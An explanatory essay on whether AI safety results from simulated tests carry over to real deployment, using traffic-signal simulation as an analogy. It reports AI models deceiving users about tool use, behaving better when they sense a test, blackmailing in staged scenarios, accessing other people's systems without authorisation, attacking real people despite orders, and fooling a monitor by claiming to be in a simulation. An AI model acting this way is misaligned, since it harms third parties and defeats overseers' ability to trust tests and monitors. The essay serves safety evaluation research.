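A signal policy fails on the street because the street differs from the simulator. A language model may also behave differently in real use because it can tell when it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reported that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

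In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured how far alignment results from simulated environments carried over at OpenAI. They used GPT-5.2 to produce the transcripts and, in separate calls, to judge them.

| Measure | Real conversations | Staged alignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test when asked directly | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
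| Model's reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% |
| Model reasoned about how it was being overseen | 0.12% | 62–76% |

The first row measures what a model can work out when asked, and the other two measure what came up while it was working. The figure in the second row is probably too low, because awareness of being tested can affect a model without appearing in its text. Anthropic wrote that evaluation awareness in its June 2026 model, Mythos 5, was significant and "not always verbalized". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in six models, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the models' internal activity. The classifier may have picked up differences in format or topic that the models do not act on.

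Telling a model that it is in real use doesn't solve the problem. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose instructions described a real deployment still indicated that they were being tested 15% to 55% of the time. Text in the style of an AI researcher raised that rate further.

Awareness matters only if it changes behaviour, and *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that it could do so in either direction. A model might behave well because someone is checking, or badly because nothing in a simulation has consequences. If q is the share of runs in which a model treats the situation as a test, then:

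measured rate = q × (rate when it treats the situation as a test) + (1 − q) × (rate when it does not)

One informal experiment suggests how large the difference could be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered a dishonest shortcut. The model took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line in the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, from 57% to 53%. With 34% and 7% as the two rates in the formula, a test that the model recognised nine times out of ten would measure a rate of about 10%. The rate in real use would be about 33% if the model mistook 5% of situations for tests.

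The figures come from one environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls them tentative. The added line might also have reminded the model to behave. But the model looked unusually honest on most of peralice's other planted shortcuts and still cheated on an ordinary coding task with a flawed scoring system. A city would have a similar problem if it tested a signal only on days when drivers knew about the test.

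According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 differ only in their safeguards, so Anthropic's own figures for Mythos 5.2 cover the same model. The Mythos 5.2 system card reports that in 43% of transcripts from automated behaviour audits, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema complains that the card does not report whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. The card therefore gives some information about q in the formula, but not about either of the two rates.

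*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

Researchers are trying to lower q by making tests more realistic. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the simulator drafts several versions of its next move, a copy of the model under test critiques their realism, and the simulator continues with the version that looks most like real use. Combining this with a second technique made tests harder to tell from real use than either technique did alone. But judged realism is a proxy, and the method can only remove flaws that the critic reports.

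### Forecasts checked against real conversations

Williams and colleagues also tested the premise directly, by comparing a simulation's forecast with what happened after release. To build the simulation, they took conversations that ChatGPT users had had with an older model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as forbidden content or deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the researchers ran the same graders on real traffic. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026.

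Among the kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave, was correct 54% of the time for the same categories, close to chance. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

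A simpler baseline was harder to beat, as in the traffic experiments. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted rates more accurately than a forecast of no change from the previous model in only 11 of 20 categories, and it was no better on average. It was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, so it was most useful where a developer would most need a warning.

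The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To rule out changes in what users ask, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. The large errors remained, so they came from differences between the replay software and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

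Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before that release, but they ran the check afterwards and it covers only one fairly common behaviour.

Rare failures are a harder problem. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has less than a 10% chance of including one. A 95% chance would take about 30 million conversations. Even then, old conversations may not trigger the failure if the new model has abilities that nobody could use before.

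The main forecasts also excluded business customers and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and services outside the conversation, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk causing the harms under study. For agents, the researchers had another model simulate the tools' replies, using a copy of the code, records of past replies and read-only access to networks. A judge model asked to pick the real transcript chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulating model lacked those aids.

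Outsiders cannot repeat the study with OpenAI's private data, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. OpenAI notes that the WildChat predictions were worst for technical and agentic misbehaviour, where use has changed most since then.

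### The dispute over contrived scenarios

Critics argue that we can learn little about real use from staged tests. In July 2025, AISI researchers wrote that many tests for scheming relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and led to exaggerated conclusions. They compared the field to 1970s research that credited chimpanzees with sign language. According to Transformer, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, called the methodology "effectively designed to grab headlines". José Orallo of Cambridge University objected to researchers trying a prompt, getting a bad result and announcing a discovery. Orallo thinks they should ask how likely the behaviour is, under what conditions it becomes likelier, and why.

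A different criticism is that models may be giving researchers what they seem to want. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* argues this partly from its finding that models often suspect a test. A scheming model that noticed a test should behave well, so one that misbehaves anyway may be trying to please the researchers. This assumes that a scheming model always acts on its suspicion. Anthropic's blackmail study provides some evidence against the criticism. As Simon Willison quotes it, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more when its reasoning stated that the scenario was real. Those runs may have differed from the others in other ways, so the comparison does not settle the question.

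Defenders reply that a staged test can be useful without predicting how often a behaviour will occur. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* argues that such tests show that a dangerous behaviour can occur under specific conditions. *AIs will be used in unhinged configurations* adds that common prompting tricks, odd software choices and bugs create plenty of strange set-ups in real use. Sören Mindermann, who worked on the blackmail study, told Transformer that AISI's criticisms apply only to some of the research, as AISI states in its paper.

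Some of the disagreement goes away when researchers change one feature of a scenario at a time. Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed the press and the FBI when asked to write audit logs about a company's documents. *What can be learned from scary demos?* describes follow-up work in which many other models did the same if they had an email tool. When the models had only a command line connected to the internet, only Opus 4 still did. In some versions the documents said that the AI was to be shut down, and the same analysis found that this mattered for Opus 4 but not for Claude Sonnet 4. Such comparisons come closer to answering Orallo's questions than a single alarming transcript does, but they do not show how often a real company's documents would resemble the ones in these tests.

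Clear cases of a staged test revealing a specific fault that users later encountered are hard to find. Calculator hacking comes close, but it turned up in real use first, and the simulation that could have exposed it used real conversations. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user "I can blackmail you", so such threats can occur outside a test. But the chatbot only wrote this in a chat and took no action with anyone's emails. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that deployed models did not consistently show the abilities that would let them escape human control, although researchers had seen basic forms of those abilities in the laboratory.

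Staged tests have nonetheless changed at least one developer's judgement of its own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of uncertainty following incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had listed among its limitations that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed.

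## Judging an alignment claim that was tested only in simulation

A developer who reports that a training method makes a model behave safely resembles a researcher who reports that a controller cuts delay in the SUMO traffic simulator. Both have measured behaviour in an artificial environment, and readers have to decide how well the result will hold outside it. The history of learned signals suggests seven questions to ask.

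| Question | A good answer | What a bad answer should do to confidence |
|---|---|---|
| What does the environment leave out? | A list of omissions, with separate tests of the most dangerous ones | Limit the claim to the situations tested |
| Is the score the goal or a proxy? | The score counts the harmful act itself, and people have checked the grader | Stop treating a better score as better behaviour until a different measure agrees |
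| Was the baseline well tuned? | The same model without the method, and cheaper remedies such as a better prompt | Credit the method only with its lead over the best cheap remedy |
| Does the result hold across environments, seeds and final versions? | Many scenarios chosen in advance, several training runs, and scores for the version that users get | Ignore small differences and treat the best score as an upper limit |
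| Has it survived a deliberate change of conditions? | Outsiders changed the conditions and the result held | Cut confidence sharply, even if every other answer is good |
| What stands between the model and its real actions? | Separate checks that work even when the model is wrong | Expect mistakes to cause their full harm |
| Is there any field measurement, and by whom? | A forecast made before release, which outsiders compare with real use | Keep confidence in real-world safety low |

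Good answers to some of these questions don't make up for a bad answer to another. A signal controller could beat good baselines at many junctions and still fail when its lights changed 20 seconds late.

### The claim

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is a good case to try the questions on. It clearly describes the methods Anthropic used to stop its models from blackmailing people in staged tests, and nearly all its evidence comes from simulation.

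The researchers concluded that the misbehavior came mainly from a gap in the training data, because nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of chats without tools and had not prepared them to act on their own with access to a mailbox. They added several kinds of data to Claude Sonnet 4's training and measured its average rate of misbehavior across three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

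| Added training data | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of a model declining to misbehave in similar scenarios | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with the model also explaining its values | 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of the same kind | 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The advice data worked best for its size, although in those conversations the user faces the dilemma and the model only advises. In another experiment, blackmail fell from 65% to 19% after the team trained a model on stories about AIs behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter version for general readers, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test, whereas Opus 4 blackmailed up to 96% of the time.

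### What the tests left out

Kutasov and colleagues write that they cannot rule out harmful actions in situations their tests don't cover. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic found such a situation in its own records. It gives new models hacking exercises on practice machines, and it had told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error left some exercises connected. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other people's systems.

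Two of the models were Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. Both came after Opus 4.5, the model with which Anthropic began applying the new methods to all its production models. In a review published in early September, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had found no sign of misalignment this severe. It had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained mixed evidence about whether it was real. The blackmail tests were good evidence about office dilemmas, but they did not cover this other setting, where the same models acted badly.

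### The score and the goal

Safety scores often measure what people care about only indirectly. Researchers first turn an idea such as honesty into a set of scenarios, then turn the model's answers into a number. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) calls this a proxy of a proxy. Only 38% of the benchmarks it reviewed tied their definitions or proxies to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard.

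The blackmail rate is better than most such scores because it counts the harmful act itself, but it can still be misleading. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios similar to the test lowered the score without improving results on a separate, broader audit. Anthropic had trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, this way. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. Haiku 4.5's perfect score is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

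Automated audits add another proxy, because a language model often does the grading. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. That model had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74% of calls when the prompt said that the correct one would help train future models out of such refusals, and in 3% when the prompt reversed the consequence. A stricter definition of compliance cut the 74% to about 7%. These are not typical error rates, because the researchers picked refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, but they show why people need to check the grader.

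### Cheaper explanations for the gain

Kutasov and colleagues compared each trained model with the same model without the added data, and they removed steps from their method to see which ones mattered. When they removed the step in which Claude rewrites each piece of advice to fit the constitution, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. Many traffic papers made much weaker comparisons.

They report no comparison with a good instruction in the prompt, which takes almost no work to add. In *Constitutional adapters* (2026), a prompt containing constitutional text worked better than an ordinary safety prompt in similar staged scenarios, although prompts had no significant effect in a broader audit. A prompt might therefore achieve part of the gain.

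Some of the improvement may also come from the form of the new data rather than the reasons in it. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested this on a small open model. They trained it to put the answers to maths questions in a box, then counted how often it boxed its answers to other questions. It did so 10% of the time after training on examples alone, 95% when a sentence stating the rule was added, and 63% when an irrelevant sentence was added in the same place. This supports the idea that stating reasons helps a behaviour spread, but also suggests that a fair test needs a control with irrelevant text, which Kutasov and colleagues do not report.

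The perfect scores are less informative than the experiments on Sonnet 4. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that all four models tested refused the published blackmail scenario, and attributes this to developers' training now covering it. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), even the starting model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, never blackmailed anyone in a slightly modified version of the scenario. A test that every model passes cannot show that one company's method works, just as a junction with little traffic cannot separate good controllers from bad ones. Sonnet 4 finished its basic training before Anthropic published the scenario, so it could not have learned about the test during that training.

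### Seeds, versions and perfect scores

The text of *Teaching Claude Why* mentions error bars but not how many times the team repeated each training run with a new seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five models trained on the same data with different seeds all became more harmful than the original model, but their scores sometimes differed substantially. Chance is unlikely to explain a fall from 22% to 3%, but it could easily explain the difference between 2% and 1%, which Kutasov and colleagues put within their error bars.

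Small differences can still matter when a company chooses which version to release. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had practised on deliberately impossible tasks where the only rewarded behaviour was accepting failure. The other version scored slightly worse on alignment, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Employees also found it more useful, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers that a mistake and says that dropping the practice probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour.

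A perfect score also means little without the number of runs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a result with no failures should change someone's mind. If a risky model fails at rate p₁ and a safer one at rate p₀, then after n independent runs without a failure:

odds that the model is risky = earlier odds × ((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))ⁿ

Suppose a model is equally likely to be a risky one or a safer one that resorts to blackmail half as often. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 520 runs without a failure lower the probability that the model is the risky one from 50% to 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same runs lower it only to 44%. A perfect score on a few hundred staged dilemmas can therefore rule out common blackmail, but it provides almost no evidence about rare blackmail.

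### Changing the conditions

When Kutasov and colleagues gave the AI in the scenario a name other than Claude, Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more, so part of its good behaviour depended on the character it was playing. They also checked whether the gains survived further reinforcement learning. Small models that started out better aligned remained better aligned than the others, but the extra training used tasks designed to make models less harmful.

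A harder test is to train the model on tasks that reward cheating. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), document training made a model appear to have absorbed the intended beliefs, but it still became more misaligned once it learned to cheat for reward. The comparison used four or five training runs per condition and scored the final version of the model from each run. De la Fuente and Conmy found that even harmless later training could erase an alignment behaviour while leaving the model's abilities intact. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat when a task rewards cheating.

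Lynch and colleagues tried new staged scenarios, with 20 runs per model. In one, a company founder asks an assistant to help hide a suspicious payment. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, and the Claude models in zero to eight. In another, the model works on an AI experiment that it has objected to. No Claude model secretly sabotaged the experiment, but Opus 4.5, whose blackmail rate was zero, openly interfered without permission in eight runs. The researchers were searching for failures and warn against ranking models by these numbers. The results are consistent with a real but incomplete improvement.

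The most damaging test came from outside Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute had its own incident in July 2026, in which Mythos 5 tried to harm real people who had nothing to do with its exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, re-created the situation with simulated tools. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence to the model's notes that the people were real and outside the exercise. As the evidence grew, the model more often said, when asked, that continuing would harm real people, but it continued in every run. When the researchers also added an explicit order not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A test that only asks a model what it would do could have missed this behavior.

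### Safeguards and field evidence

The models in Anthropic's incidents ran without the anti-hacking safeguards that the company's released products have. Anthropic replayed three of the incidents and found that the filters from its public model, Fable 5, would have blocked all three. A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model had written that everything was simulated and the monitor treated this as true. With the model's reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. The conflict monitor in a signal cabinet avoids this problem because it checks only the lamps.

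Safeguards like these support a claim that a product is safe. They do not support a claim that training made the model behave well.

Kutasov and colleagues report no measurements from real use. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own tests and training, and found no other incidents as serious as the four. It also agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate independently. The search is useful evidence about rare, severe failures in the company's own work, but it does not measure how often the model misbehaves for customers. At OpenAI, Williams and colleagues came closer to a good answer by fixing their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates. *SimVerity* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that act in the physical world, and measures how often those that passed in simulation fail after deployment.

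### The verdict

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) offers a scale for grading such evidence. Studies are rated on whether they measure what they are meant to measure, cover its full scope, and carry over to real use. One insufficient rating makes the evidence "speculative". Mostly cautionary ratings make a claim "weakly plausible", and mostly reasonable ones make it "highly plausible". None of the 19 graded studies of dangerous AI behaviour rated high on carrying over to real use. The scale also works for claims of safety, but the grade depends on how much the claim covers.

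| Claim | Grade | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The training reduces misbehaviour in the staged tests | Highly plausible | Large effects, informative comparisons, and a model that had not read about the test |
| It improves behaviour in simulated situations unlike the training data | Weakly plausible | The broader audit improved, but results in new scenarios were mixed and the gains may not survive other training |
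| Models trained this way act safely as agents in real use | Speculative | No field measurement, and later incidents that the tests had not predicted |

The lowest grade does not mean the training failed. The incidents happened in hacking exercises, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. When it trained a version of Mythos 5 on more alignment tasks, it also found less of the biased reasoning that preceded the harm, which supports the argument for broader training. Kutasov and colleagues claim only the first two, and warn that a score of 0% does not guarantee safety. Readers who see only the perfect score could easily mistake it for the third.

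### Where the comparison with signals fails

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence about a language model than about a signal policy, because a language model, unlike a signal policy, may detect that it is in a simulator. A language model can also mistake real use for a test. In the incidents, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation when it was connected to the real internet. Anthropic suspects that models tend to conclude this because so much of their training takes place in simulated environments.

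It is risky to excuse a model's bad behaviour in a test on the grounds that it recognised the test. In Anthropic's simulated version of a hacking exercise, Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in 33% of 150 runs, each time after correctly stating that the situation was fake. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, because a model may also mistake a real situation for a fake one.

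In other respects, language models are easier to test than traffic signals. A simulated car only approximates a real driver, but a saved user message is exactly the text a deployed model would receive. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, their three measures of test awareness stayed within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in deployment. This advantage is smaller for agents, because testers have to simulate their tools.

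AI companies can also collect field evidence much faster. The Lemgo team made nine comparisons at one junction, while Williams and colleagues could check about 1.3 million conversations. But harm can occur before anyone looks for it. One of Anthropic's incidents happened in January 2026, and the company did not identify it until August. Uuk and colleagues point out that a realistic trial of the most dangerous behaviours may be impossible to run responsibly. In that case the claim is still unproven, even though the researchers are not at fault for the missing field evidence.

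Research habits and slow purchasing explain much of why so few learned signals have reached real streets, so the small number doesn't prove that they fail, or that alignment methods tested in simulation will fail too. Wide adoption doesn't show that a method works, either, since companies can release a model to millions of people before anyone has measured how it behaves with them.
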